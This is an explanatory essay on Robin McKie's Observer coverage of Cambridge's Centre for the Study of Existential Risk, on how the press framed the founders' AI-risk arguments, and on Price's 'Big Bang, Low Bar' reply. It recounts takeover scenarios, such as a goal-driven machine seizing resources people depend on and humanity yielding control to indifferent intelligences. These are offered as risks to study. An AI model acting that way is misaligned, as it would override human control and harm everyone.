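# Robin McKie's Observer coverage of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

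## Robin McKie, the Cambridge centre and the record of what he wrote about it

Robin McKie was science editor of the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, for about 40 years. Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studies threats that could end humanity, including machine intelligence. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, began to set it up in 2012. Its subject was well within McKie's field, and he held his post throughout the centre's first twelve years. His only known article about the centre dates from July 2023, when CSER was to become part of a larger institute.

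An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Few newspaper readers will ever check such a risk for themselves, so a good deal depends on framing, the choice of headline, image, comparison and sources that shapes how readers take a story. Stories about machines had a settled frame long before the centre existed. *‘The Robots are Coming!’* (Atkinson, 2017), a paper by a historian of design, took its title from a 1953 magazine article about early computers that warned Americans of an invasion by "a horde of mechanical men". In June 2016 the cover of New Scientist read "When Machines Take Over".

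### McKie at the Observer

McKie studied mathematics and psychology at Glasgow University, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *McKie, Robin*. He worked as a reporter on the Edinburgh Evening News, covered science for the Times Higher Education Supplement from 1978 to 1982, and became the Observer's science editor in 1984. An author page at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the magazine that sets the Doomsday Clock, lists him as science and environment editor (*Robin McKie*).

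Most of his books for adults are about biology. He wrote *The Book of Man*, on the human genome project, with the geneticist Walter Bodmer, and *African Exodus*, on the origin of modern humans in Africa, with Christopher Stringer. But he was also familiar with large technological dangers before anyone proposed a centre for them in Cambridge. Two of his early books are about disasters. *Panic*, from 1986, is a history of AIDS, and he wrote *Chernobyl: The End of the Nuclear Dream* with others the year after the reactor exploded. He also wrote for children, including a 1986 book called *Robots*.

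McKie's best-known story is about Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland had cloned her, and the journal Nature was to publish their paper on Thursday 27 February 1997. Dolly was seven months old when McKie got the tip, but Wilson (2012) recounts in *24. British journalism’s greatest ever scoops* that he did not at first think the science was possible. His story ran on the Observer's front page the Sunday before the paper was due. Press Gazette, the trade magazine of British journalism, later ranked it 24th among the country's greatest scoops.

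McKie looked back on his time as the Observer's science editor in a Guardian podcast of 15 April 2025, *What 40 years as Observer science editor has taught Robin McKie*, in which Madeleine Finlay interviewed him. According to the episode's description, he talked about the structure of DNA, what the HIV/AIDS pandemic had taught him about misinformation, and two stories that failed to live up to their hype, cold fusion and the millennium bug. In 1989 two chemists claimed to have achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature, but other laboratories could not reproduce it. The millennium bug was the fear that computers which stored the year as two digits would fail at the start of 2000.

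The description does not mention AI, so its reference to the millennium bug, a scare about computers, is not evidence of McKie's attitude to AI. During his career, one result that sounded impossible turned out to be real, and another that sounded momentous turned out not to be. That experience gave him reason to be cautious about a forecast about thinking machines, but also reason not to dismiss it.

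### How the centre began

In the summer of 2011 Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Tallinn and asked him what he was working on. Price (2013) recalled the conversation in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the New York Times. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident related to artificial intelligence as of heart disease or cancer, and he spent much of his time trying to improve the odds. Price already knew the theory behind the worry, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than people could design still cleverer ones, which could do the same in turn, and he called this an intelligence explosion. But Price had never met anyone from the software business who treated it as urgent.

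Price was moving to Cambridge to take up the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy, and he already knew Rees, who was master of Trinity College and a former president of the Royal Society. Rees had long spoken publicly about the dangers of new technology, especially biotechnology. Price saw himself as a "catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn and their circles. He took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity, and the three of them started to plan a centre.

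Tallinn also made his case in a February 2012 lecture for the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, which Loveless (2012) reported on in *The Intelligence Stairway*. He warned that overly intelligent machines could end human existence by causing an ecological catastrophe. He argued that nobody knew the probability, but that it was above zero and therefore deserved attention. The danger would come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Loveless described as machines with self-awareness. Atkinson gives the more usual definition, based only on ability, of a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can.

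The difference matters in a newspaper story because, if AGI means a conscious machine, readers will naturally picture a resentful robot. The founders' argument doesn't require machines to be conscious, and Price deliberately avoided that idea. He advised readers to ask what intelligence does rather than what it is. On his account, human intelligence lets us control the environment better than any other species can. The worry is that machines might do this better still, whether or not they could write philosophy or enjoy a sunset.

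Price's case had three steps. First, the level and shape of human intelligence are accidents of biology, because a brain has to pass through a birth canal, run on roughly 1,000 calories a day and arise by mutation and selection. Second, this intelligence has hardly changed for many thousands of years, and it accounts for the success of the species. Price compared it to a mountain on which people have always lived. Third, people are likely to use technology to get round these biological limits, by altering human minds or building machines with comparable powers, and the mountain will then start to move.

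Price knew that the third step would be the most disputed. To those who said that machines could never match brains, he replied that brains already produce intelligence, so anyone who understands how they do it can in principle copy it. He then asked the doubters how far they thought AI could get, perhaps to the level of a fish or an early mammal. Wherever they drew the line, he said, they had to explain what biology did next that no machine could do. He also described the accident that most worried people in the field, in which a machine with a simple goal, such as making furniture, works out that it could make far more by seizing resources on which people depend. This is a version of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a powerful machine does catastrophic harm in pursuing a trivial goal it has been given.

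Price saw no good reason to think that the change would never come, or that it was too far off to care about, so he concluded that someone should prepare. This holds up well as an argument for studying the question, but it is a weak forecast because it shifts the burden of proof and gives no date or probability. Tallinn compared such preparation to wearing a seat belt, which most people think sensible even when the risk of a crash is low.

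Price also acknowledged how little agreement there was. He did not claim great expertise, and he had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been in the taxi. A Cambridge zoologist he had met feared designer bacteria most and found the AI risk comparatively far-fetched. Price expected trouble with the public, since worrying about catastrophe might have the same "image problems" as wearing a seat belt in the back of a cab.

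The centre's founders defined existential risks more narrowly than is usual. They meant, roughly, catastrophic risks to the species that are "our fault" because they come from human technology. Asteroids and great volcanic eruptions could also destroy humanity, but Price considered these better studied and arguably minor by comparison. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then the centre's executive director, later gave a definition that didn't limit the cause. In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, he began with any threat "that might wipe out humanity".

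Tallinn was the centre's first funder. He gave it close to $200,000 in 2012, according to *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Mara Hvistendahl's profile of him in Popular Science. He spread his giving among 11 organisations, including the centre, each with a different approach to AI safety, hoping that one would work.

That sum did not pay for an institute, and for some time the centre hardly existed. The University of Cambridge publicised the plan in November 2012 as a proposal. Two months later Price was still signing himself co-founder of a project to establish the centre. In September 2013 The Independent described it as only "a loose coalition of scholars", and Rees hoped to announce major funding before the end of the year. The usual founding date of 2012 is therefore when the centre was planned and received its first gift. Journalists had several possible news pegs over the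 next few years, but none was an opening day.

In 2016, CSER produced its first offshoot, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a Cambridge AI research centre headed by Price. Stephen Hawking spoke at the launch on 19 October. The Conversation reported that he repeated his fear that powerful AI could end humanity, and added that it might equally be one of the best things ever to happen to it.

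### What McKie wrote in those years

No report by McKie on the centre's founding or early work has been found, though the Observer's print or online archives may hold one. His known articles related to the subject are later, from 2018 and 2023.

The Japan Times carried McKie's work while the centre was taking shape. Its author page, *Robin Mckie*, lists fifteen pieces between February 2013 and April 2014, on subjects including golden rice, identical twins, the theory that human ancestors were aquatic apes, fracking in Lancashire, the Curiosity rover on Mars, the Gaia space telescope and the extinction of giant prehistoric animals. None of them is about the centre or AI. Editors in Tokyo chose these pieces for their own readers, so the list is only a sample of his output, and we can't tell from it what he left out.

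It does show that he was still interested in whether scientists should do what they were becoming able to do. One of the fifteen is about cloning a mammoth, with a headline about whether anyone should. Another is about the British debate over germ-line gene therapy, which makes changes that a patient's children can inherit. Both subjects are in biotechnology, the field that worried Rees most.

Atkinson's list of AI articles provides a rough check for the years just after. He looked through about eighteen months of the Guardian and the Observer, up to early 2017, and listed 34 significant articles on AI, none of them by McKie. Going by his bibliography, ten of the 34 appeared in the Observer, and John Naughton, the paper's technology columnist, wrote four of those. The other six were by writers such as Tim Adams, Clemency Burton-Hill and Ian Tucker, and several ran in the New Review or the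 Tech Monthly supplement.

The most likely explanation is that the Observer's technology and features writers covered AI, and the science editor had plenty of other work. However, Atkinson called his search "a quick look", and it starts in mid-2015, well after the centre was founded. The search makes a lost McKie article on AI from 2015 or 2016 less likely, but it doesn't cover 2012 or 2013.

Anyone searching for such an article can easily credit one paper's work to the other's writers. The Observer and the Guardian had separate staffs, but they shared an owner and a website until April 2025, when the Observer passed to the news company Tortoise Media. An Observer article from those years therefore has a Guardian web address and appears beside Guardian articles on the same subject. Atkinson counted the two papers as "just one newspaper". The Guardian published a profile of the centre in 2014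 and reran Hvistendahl's piece on Tallinn in March 2019, but neither is by McKie or from the Observer.

The piece easiest to misattribute to McKie is an interview that his *Observer* colleague Ian Tucker (2019) conducted in August 2019 with Rees, one of the centre's founders. It covered the centre's central concerns, and Tucker asked about the centre by name. Rees replied that in a closely connected world a small group, or even one person, could set off an effect that spread across the globe. Tucker suggested that the same connections ought to make it easier to keep watch, but Rees was doubtful. He said that the International Atomic Energy Agency can monitor compliance with nuclear rules, but that governments have had minimal success in enforcing drug or tax laws worldwide, and he expected rules on cyber technology and biotechnology to be harder to enforce as well. The centre announced the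 piece on its website as an interview with "the Observer/Guardian newspaper".

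## How other journalists presented the centre from 2012 to 2014, and how its staff responded

The centre first drew wide publicity when the University of Cambridge announced plans for it in a long press release on Sunday 25 November 2012. Within two days Google News listed 119 sources for the story. The Guardian ran a much longer profile in August 2014, and a man who was helping to set up the centre then publicly explained what he disliked about the profile. McKie is not known to have written any of the coverage on either occasion, but it shows how newspapers could change the founders' argument when reporting it.

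### The argument in the press release

The release, titled "Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future", names biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change among the centre's subjects, but it begins with I. J. Good and nearly all of it is about machine intelligence.

In a 1965 paper, Good predicted that people would soon build an "ultra-intelligent machine". He called it humanity's last invention, because machines could do the inventing after the intelligence explosion. Good thought that human survival depended on building such a machine. The Cambridge founders accepted his mechanism but feared that the machine could threaten human survival.

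Price then said that intelligence may well escape the limits of biology "at some point, this century or next". He and Tallinn argued that the complexity required for thought has an upper limit, because the human brain fits inside a skull, while computing power was doubling every two years, in line with the trend known as Moore's law. They thought it irresponsible to assume that computing power would never reach that limit.

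The comparison is looser than it sounds, since Moore's law describes how many transistors fit on a chip, and a faster chip is no more intelligent without the right program. Price and Tallinn partly conceded this in The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence*, where they made the same case at greater length. They wrote that nobody yet knew exactly how human thought differed from the machine learning of the day, or therefore how large the gap was, but they thought some trends pointed to the middle of the century.

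They thought the critical moment would come when computers could write programs as well as people can. In the longer article, they explained that a computer that wins at chess hurts only a few grandmasters' pride, but one that outperforms people at writing software can set the speed and direction of technology. Progress would then move at the speed of computers instead of the speed of human thought and conversation.

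Price used gorillas to explain why this might be dangerous. He said they are dying out because people control the environment to suit themselves, not because people are actively hostile to them. He and Tallinn argued that a machine would probably be similarly indifferent to humans. Humans value love, happiness and survival because of how they evolved. A computer program has no such history, so it would inherit neither those values nor any hostility.

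The gorilla example is a good reply to anyone who thinks a dangerous machine must be angry. It is less useful for judging whether people would ever lose control, because gorillas didn't design humans or influence what we would want, whereas engineers have some influence over what a machine is for. Price and Tallinn saw this influence as the best reason for optimism, provided that people used it.

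Both men stressed how uncertain all this was, and took the uncertainty as a reason for research. Price said that if the risk was real, serious researchers added to the danger by avoiding the subject because it sounded like science fiction. He wanted Cambridge to give the subject some "academic respectability". It therefore mattered to the project that many newspapers illustrated the story with a film robot.

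### What reporters kept and what they dropped

The Associated Press, an American news agency, sent out one of the more careful short versions, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012). Hui mentioned HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but she also quoted Price's warning about "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". She included his comparison with the animals that people have endangered by spreading across the planet, and his admission that many thought the concern "flakey".

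Hui did not mention Good, the intelligence explosion or the argument about brains and chips. Her readers could see why a cleverer machine might be dangerous, but had only Price's word that anyone would build one. She also left out biotechnology. In the release, Price had said that "our technologies" in general might threaten human existence, while Hui applied the phrase to "super intelligent technology".

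The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* uses much the same quotations but credits them to another agency, AFP. The BBC placed a picture above them of the robot from *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which machines hunt people. The word "uprising" in the headline suggests machines that revolt over a grievance, but Price said a few paragraphs later that he did not mean machines of that kind.

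The Register, a jokey British technology news site, went further with the headline "Cambridge boffins fear 'Pandora's Unboxing' and RISE of the MACHINES". Its opening line compared the machines to the Terminator and HAL, but the rest of the article stayed close to the release, listing the other risks and including Tallinn's remark about dying in an AI accident.

*Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a post on LessWrong, an online forum whose members had discussed dangerous AI for years, quotes The Register's opening. One member went through the 16 stories collected there. Eight had a picture from the Terminator films and 11 mentioned the films in their text. Only New Scientist's had no Terminator picture and no reference to HAL or Arnold Schwarzenegger. One enthusiast chose this small sample, but the pattern is strong enough that a fairer selection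 would probably show it too. On radio, WNYC Studios introduced an interview with Rees by playing a clip from the first Terminator film.

In New Scientist, Coghlan (2012) covered the centre without referring to the film, treating AI as one danger among several. His article, *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*, listed robots that escape control alongside nuclear war, laboratory-made plagues and climate change, and quoted Rees first. He also exaggerated, opening with a warning that the end could be near unless we "constrain our own technological ingenuity", although in the release Price had asked only for research.

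Fox News' *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University* made a different kind of change. It quotes Price as saying that "we risk yielding control over the planet" to intelligences that are indifferent to us. Almost the same sentence appears in his article with Tallinn for The Conversation, but there the two men were setting out what they called the pessimistic view, and they limited it to computers that match people in the areas that matter to technological progress. Fox News presented the claim as Price's own opinion and left out that limit.

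Some writers made fun of the founders themselves. The Canadian magazine Maclean's ran the headline *Three technophobes join forces to battle the rise of the machines*, an odd description of a group that included a creator of Skype. The magazine also called Rees a longstanding "technology alarmist". The founders usually mentioned the benefits of technology along with the dangers. In the abstract for *Existential Risk*, a public lecture at Cambridge, Price, Rees and Tallinn (2014) promised "enormous" benefits if people could avoid the pitfalls.

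In December 2012 the New Statesman, a British political weekly, published *Waiting for the end of the world* (Brooks, 2012), which mocked the centre. According to a popular reading of the Mayan calendar, the world would end that month, and Brooks joked that Cambridge was leaving its study of existential risk rather late. He called Rees a "noted doom-monger", but he also made three objections that deserve an answer.

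He first doubted the technological threats. He wrote that most of humanity had survived every past pandemic, and that engineers had been trying for decades to make self-aware machines without success. Even if they succeeded, he added, the machines might not want to destroy us. The point about pandemics has some force, although nobody designed the earlier viruses to kill. But his reply on AI doesn't answer the founders' argument, which requires neither self-awareness nor a wish to destroy anyone, though someone who knew the argument only through the Terminator could easily assume it did.

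Brooks then said that natural disasters were much scarier. He expected a catastrophic supervolcano eruption within the next 100,000 years, and an asteroid impact of global importance perhaps twice in a million years. Those rates come to roughly one chance in 1,000 and one in 5,000 per century. They are low enough to support Price's view that natural risks are comparatively minor, but the release gave no figure for technological risks to compare them with.

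His last objection was that projects like the Cambridge one tended to pick disasters that would mainly hurt rich countries, while rising seas threatened poorer places with "total wipeout". He imagined a Project for Existential Risk in Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific state, whose islanders might conclude that a small nuclear war among the major powers would solve their most pressing problem. The founders could reply that they meant the survival of the whole species, and extreme climate change was on their list. The objection is still a fair one to put to people choosing which catastrophes to study, and few other reporters raised it.

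### Rees's article and its headline

The emphasis on machines was already in the university's press release, which opened with Good, mentioned that he advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, and quoted Price on a "Pandora's box" moment. Reporters could have drawn on these details for their references to HAL and for The Register's Pandora joke.

The founders also had different priorities. Price and Tallinn stressed AI, while Rees put biological threats first, as a contributor to the LessWrong discussion pointed out. Rees had offered bets that a biological disaster would kill about a million people within a few years. The Independent reported that at a science festival in 2013 he began his list of the new century's dangers with bioterrorism and ended it with hostile computers. That order is consistent with his priorities, though it proves little by itself. He described the centre's subjects to the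 website io9 as "rather understudied threats", many of them improbable but all with tremendous consequences.

Rees made this case himself in a short article for the Guardian in November 2012 about the neglect of unlikely events with terrible consequences. In remarks that Fox News quoted, he complained that people "fret unduly" about carcinogens in food, train crashes and low-level radiation while they ignore such events. The Guardian's headline called the centre's work "Terminator studies". The LessWrong member who counted the film references found none in Rees's text, which dealt more with other risks than with AI. Anyone who read only the headline would have got a version of Price and Tallinn's concern about AI that neither of them held, and Rees was the founder who worried about AI least.

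An early response to the coverage came from a new LessWrong member who introduced himself as Sean, a project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University centre that studied the same kinds of risk. He had no official role in the Cambridge project yet. He said its founders had run a "deliberate and well-orchestrated" media campaign, although they had not hired anyone and were still looking for seed money. He called the Sunday Times article "a bit unfortunate" and warned that its more controversial statements were the journalist's own. But he was pleased on the whole, because he thought even getting the term "existential risk" into print was a gain.

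This was almost certainly Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he was a project manager in Oxford at the time, worked on establishing CSER from 2013 and became its first executive director in October 2014. He supplied material to the journalist who wrote the next big article, and was much less pleased with the result.

### The Guardian profile of August 2014

On 30 August 2014 the Guardian published a profile of the people behind the centre, under a headline that described them as a "scientific A-Team" protecting the world against deadly viruses, rogue AI and a "paperclip apocalypse". According to the photographer, Jon Tonks, the paper's Weekend magazine commissioned the profile. The writer interviewed Rees, Price, Tallinn and Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist. Tonks wanted a traditional setting for an article about technology, so he photographed them at Trinity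 College, in Rees's office and on the grass of Great Court.

Neither Tonks nor the people who discussed the profile on LessWrong named its writer, but he was very unlikely to have been McKie. The writer presented himself throughout as a newcomer to the subject and said he had never heard of the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which two people who each pursue their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. McKie had a degree in mathematics and psychology and had been the Observer's science editor for thirty years.

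Ó hÉigeartaigh complained about the profile in posts collected on *All of Sean_o_h's Comments + Replies*, a LessWrong page. The account is clearly his, because he signs one post with his full name and CSER and calls himself the centre's executive director in others. He had been closely involved in the piece. He said the journalist was conscientious and asked for background reading, but that explaining the ideas to him had been harder than expected.

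The Guardian had asked for some catastrophic scenarios, and he had sent a text full of qualifications. One scenario was about geoengineering by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. If the spraying stopped suddenly, the suppressed warming could return fast. He had written that scientists opposed using the method without deep study and wider public involvement, though pressure to use it might grow as the climate worsened. The other scenarios involved a virus altered to spread more easily and weapons made with future 3D printers. He said the published version kept his basic ideas, but its tone was more sensational than his own and its example of the altered virus went much further than he had.

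He had also tried to prevent sensationalism with a comparison. Using 1% as an illustration rather than a measured figure, he wrote that each scenario might have only a 1% chance of happening, but that society should no more accept that chance of catastrophe than an airline passenger should accept a 1% chance of a crash. The centre's researchers would work like airline safety analysts, identifying the plausible dangers and reducing a 1% risk to 0.00001%. He thought the published profile only "sort-of-addressed" this, so readers missed the reason why a sensible person might work on something that will probably never happen.

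Ó hÉigeartaigh's sharpest complaint was about the Guardian's use of the paperclip maximiser. *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, in its chapter *The Misfit Prodigy*, credits the idea to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who directed FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh had mentioned it briefly in conversation, after struggling to explain why people couldn't just outsmart something smarter than themselves. He called it a "toy example" from research papers on the goals of AI. He had left it out of the text he sent, and he did not expect the Guardian to print it as a literal fear. He thought it looked "very silly" there, perhaps on purpose.

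The Guardian's headline put the "paperclip apocalypse" beside killer viruses, as though the centre feared both in the same way, which encouraged readers to laugh at the idea before they understood it. The paperclip factory was a thought experiment, and nobody at the centre expected one to end the world, so its absurdity is no objection. A critic of the thought experiment has to show that a very capable machine would notice that its goal was foolish, or that its makers could always stop it.

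Other people on the forum liked the profile much more than he did. Ben Pace called it "one of the best pieces of X-Risk Journalism" he had seen. Another reader said it was by far the least sensational coverage he knew from anyone outside science and the organisations concerned, and that references to the Terminator had made up about 30% of the previous two articles he had read. A third found the journalist's confusion useful, because he had made himself the newcomer that television writers often add so that the other characters have to explain everything.

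These readers were comparing the profile with some very bad articles, and they already knew the argument well enough to fill in whatever the Guardian had cut. A commenter on the newspaper's site took offence at the profile's light tone, which he summed up as "Ha ha, those professors!" There is little evidence about ordinary readers, and the best of it comes from a couple of Ó hÉigeartaigh's friends who did not know the field. He asked them what they had taken from the piece, and their impression was better than he had feared. He thought Price and Tallinn's explanations had come across well.

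He said the centre's staff were considering giving interviews only when they could write the article themselves or check and edit the final text. FHI already kept a list of "safe hands" journalists, and he believed that this had improved its publicity. He leaned towards letting this article "quietly slip away". A forum member who had worked in public relations instead advised the centre to answer serious articles with its own blog posts and videos.

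If the centre's staff had been able to approve the text, they would have kept the airline comparison and removed the mention of paperclips. But few newspapers would agree to this, and readers would have less reason to trust an article that its subjects had edited. Approval might not have helped with the headline either. Rees wrote his own Guardian article in 2012, and the paper still put a reference to the Terminator above it.

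*Real guardians of the galaxy*, an ordinary interview in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, kept Ó hÉigeartaigh's qualifications. It appeared while the centre was recruiting its first researchers, the earliest of whom started in autumn 2015. The article has plenty of jokes and mentions the Terminator, but it quotes his cautions directly, and direct quotations are harder for an editor to trim than background notes. He says that most of the risks are "quite low-probability", that worries about genetically modified food are far out of proportion, and that the level of AI that troubled Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk was still a long way off. He asks readers to think of the centre as an insurance policy. He also gives a version of his lost comparison, joking that if the staff do their job nobody will ever know, because they will only have reduced a risk from 5% to 0.005%.

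Sean_o_h was still writing about press coverage nine years after the Guardian profile. On 7 June 2023 he published "A note of caution about recent AI risk coverage" on another forum. McKie's article about the centre, which again mentioned the Terminator, appeared a month later.

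## What McKie told Observer readers about machine intelligence and the centre in 2018 and 2023

McKie wrote about thinking machines in May 2018, in a feature on transhumanism, the movement to use technology to take people beyond their natural limits. He returned to the subject in July 2023 in "Apocalypse not now?", which mentions the centre. No other article of his from 2018 to 2025 is known to quote its researchers.

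### Transhumanism in 2018

Most of the 2018 feature, which the Taipei Times reprinted that month, is about bodies, from running blades and powered suits to corpses in liquid nitrogen. McKie discusses AI mainly through people who hope to merge with it. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil and his followers expected humans to merge with genuinely intelligent computers by about 2030, after which people could upload their minds to any sufficiently powerful machine. Elon Musk thought people would have to merge with machines or become redundant. McKie called the movement's grandest goals remote and, for many people, fanciful.

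Musk favoured merging with machines because he expected them to overtake people, which is close to the worry behind the centre. McKie gave his reason one sentence before turning to inequality. Blay Whitby, an AI expert at the University of Sussex, told him that history is full of groups who did harm because they believed themselves superior, and that enhanced humans really would be superior. Price had made a similar point with his gorilla example, but Whitby was describing a danger from other people.

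In the feature, McKie identified Rees as Astronomer Royal and quoted him on cryonics. Rees had told some Californian enthusiasts that he would rather end his days in an English churchyard than in a Californian refrigerator, and they called him a "deathist". He also thought that people who had themselves frozen would burden the generations expected to look after them. McKie did not mention the centre Rees had helped to found, but he had no particular reason to in a passage about cryonics.

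### "Apocalypse not now?"

Cambridge's plan for an Institute for Technology and Humanity prompted the 2023 article. The institute would bring together CSER, CFI and the newer Centre for Human-Inspired AI, whose researchers build AI systems as well as study them. Stephen Cave, a philosopher from CFI, was to run the institute.

McKie began with Cave's past as a diplomat, then reported his opinion that fears of human extinction from AI were "exaggerated". He then listed more immediate harms. Eleanor Drage, another CFI researcher, spoke about the power of the corporations that make AI and how few women work on it. She said women make up 22% of the profession and 8% of the AI scientists in films. The article contrasts Tony Stark, the rich inventor in the Iron Man films, with the Terminator, and also covers AI's potential benefits.

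The Stark comparison is cleverer than most uses of film in stories about AI. The Terminator makes people wonder what a machine might want, while Stark draws attention to the person who builds the machine and owns the company, which was Drage's subject. In 2012 newspapers had used the Terminator to illustrate the founders' fears. By 2023 it stood for a fear that sensible people had outgrown, but readers had still not heard what the founders feared, which was capable machines that are indifferent to people.

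The headline, a pun on the film title *Apocalypse Now*, similarly raises the prospect of apocalypse and dismisses it, with a question mark that makes the dismissal tentative.

McKie described CSER in a single clause and quoted none of its founders, and nobody in the article argued that the risk of extinction deserves attention. Readers learned that Cambridge had a centre for studying threats to human survival and that the man about to head its parent institute thought one of the best-known of those threats overblown, but not why anyone at the centre might disagree. Neither the founders nor the centre's staff are known to have published a response.

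### What can be said for McKie's choice

McKie's July 2023 article was about a new institute, and its future head was the obvious person to interview. The centre was also changing directors that month. *CSER new Director* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2023), published in May, named Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University in New York, to the post.

Many British academics agreed with Cave. After hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence warning about extinction on 30 May 2023, the Science Media Centre, a London press office that supplies journalists with scientists' comments, collected ten responses in *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield said that there was no existential threat "or any evidence for one". Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national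 institute for AI, thought technology companies were using the idea to draw attention away from their own decisions. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, saw it as a distraction from the erosion of democracy. Four of the ten mentioned Hollywood or a particular film.

Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath made the most useful criticism, which was that the 22-word warning gave no scenario that could kill eight billion people. Unemployment, misinformation and discrimination would not cause extinction. He thought that anyone who saw a specific path to extinction should explain it, and that this burden fell on the people who wrote the warning.

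The ten were not unanimous, however, so a reporter who relied on this collection alone could still have quoted someone on the other side. Martyn Thomas of Gresham College argued that it was prudent to treat a superintelligent machine as a threat unless someone could prove it was unable to eliminate humanity. Tony Cohn of the University of Leeds thought that human-level AI was not imminent but that the time to start planning for much more powerful systems was "certainly now".

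The university said little more when it launched the institute on 21 November 2023. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* gives Connelly, the centre's new director, his own section, but he spends most of it on nuclear war. He thought it was closer than at any time since the end of the Cold War, and warned that even a limited nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan could send up enough soot to cool the planet and cause a global famine. On AI, he mainly wanted people to learn from the secrecy of the early nuclear programmes. McKie could therefore have interviewed him at length without hearing an argument about machine intelligence.

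Cave sounded more worried in November than his one word in July, "exaggerated", suggests. He said that people needed to think about worst cases in advance to avoid them, and that technological upheaval could easily lead to revolution or civil war. These remarks are consistent with "exaggerated", but they would have given McKie's readers a fuller idea of what he meant.

### The statement of May 2023

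The warning that prompted those reactions came from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and put the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

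The centre's three founders, Rees, Price and Tallinn, and its first executive director, Ó hÉigeartaigh, are all listed as signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. They thus publicly took the position that Cave had called exaggerated, though the list gives no dates and one or more of them may have signed after McKie's article came out. This disagreement within the new institute would have made a good story.

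Signatures are weak evidence about the size of a risk. Some signatories were selling the technology, and Thomas advised watching for "anti-competitive special pleading" when an industry asks for regulation. But Hinton, Bengio and the Cambridge founders did not run AI companies, and their signatures made it hard to dismiss the concern as an idea from films, even though they did not prove the danger was real.

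Other news organisations included both sides. BBC News' *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* carried criticism of the statement and a reply from Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who said that present and future risks "shouldn't be viewed antagonistically" because work on today's problems could help with later ones. The American broadcaster PBS carried comments from David Krueger, a computer scientist who had helped to push for the statement and whose colleagues used to mock him for his worries. He said that an AI system could threaten humanity without being self-aware or setting its own goals. McKie could easily have found Krueger, who worked at Cambridge.

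### Price's reply to dismissive coverage

Within weeks of McKie's article, Price and Connelly were drafting an answer to similar coverage in other publications, though there is no sign that either man had read McKie. In June, Nature had run an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and on 5 July the Washington Post had described the risk as purely hypothetical. Their preprint, dated 23 July and posted in August, led to a joint letter in Nature and then to a longer paper by Price alone.

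*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) starts from the safety rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can ignore it. Price thought the rule was obvious but easy to forget because it had no slogan like "correlation is not causation", so he tried to supply one with his title.

Under this rule, the worse mistake determines who has to prove what. A hospital emergency department accepts many false alarms so as not to miss a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go so as not to convict the innocent. If AI might destroy humanity, wrongly dismissing the danger would be by far the worse mistake, so those who want to dismiss it have to meet a much higher standard than those who want to investigate it. Price applied this even to critics who are experts in AI, who should ask how likely they are to be wrong and whether that chance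 is small enough for a risk of this size.

His main example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets' seals, had warned that the seals could fail in the cold. Thiokol's managers first backed them, then overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the chance at about one in 100.

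Price admitted the comparison was imperfect. The Thiokol engineers had designed the part they were worried about, and AGI was not launching the next day. NASA also had a procedure for hearing warnings, even if it failed, whereas AI had no institution for this. He concluded that until one existed, the responsibility fell on others with influence over the debate, including Nature. By the same reasoning, some of it would fall on the science editor of a national newspaper.

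He based an acceptable level of risk on airlines. With about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the rate is around one accident in 10 million flights, which he offered as a very crude upper limit on the risk from AI that could threaten the species. The limit is cruder than he allowed, because airline risk is measured per flight and AI has no clear equivalent. The unit could be a year, a new model or the whole development of the technology, and the limit would mean something quite different in each case.

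The figure helps show what was missing from McKie's article. If alarming headlines lead people to think the chance of extinction is one in two when it is really one in 1,000, the fear is exaggerated 500 times over, but the risk is still 10,000 times higher than Price's limit. Cave could therefore be right about the exaggeration and Price right about the need to worry. A reader who sees only the word "exaggerated" will probably conclude that there is no need to worry.

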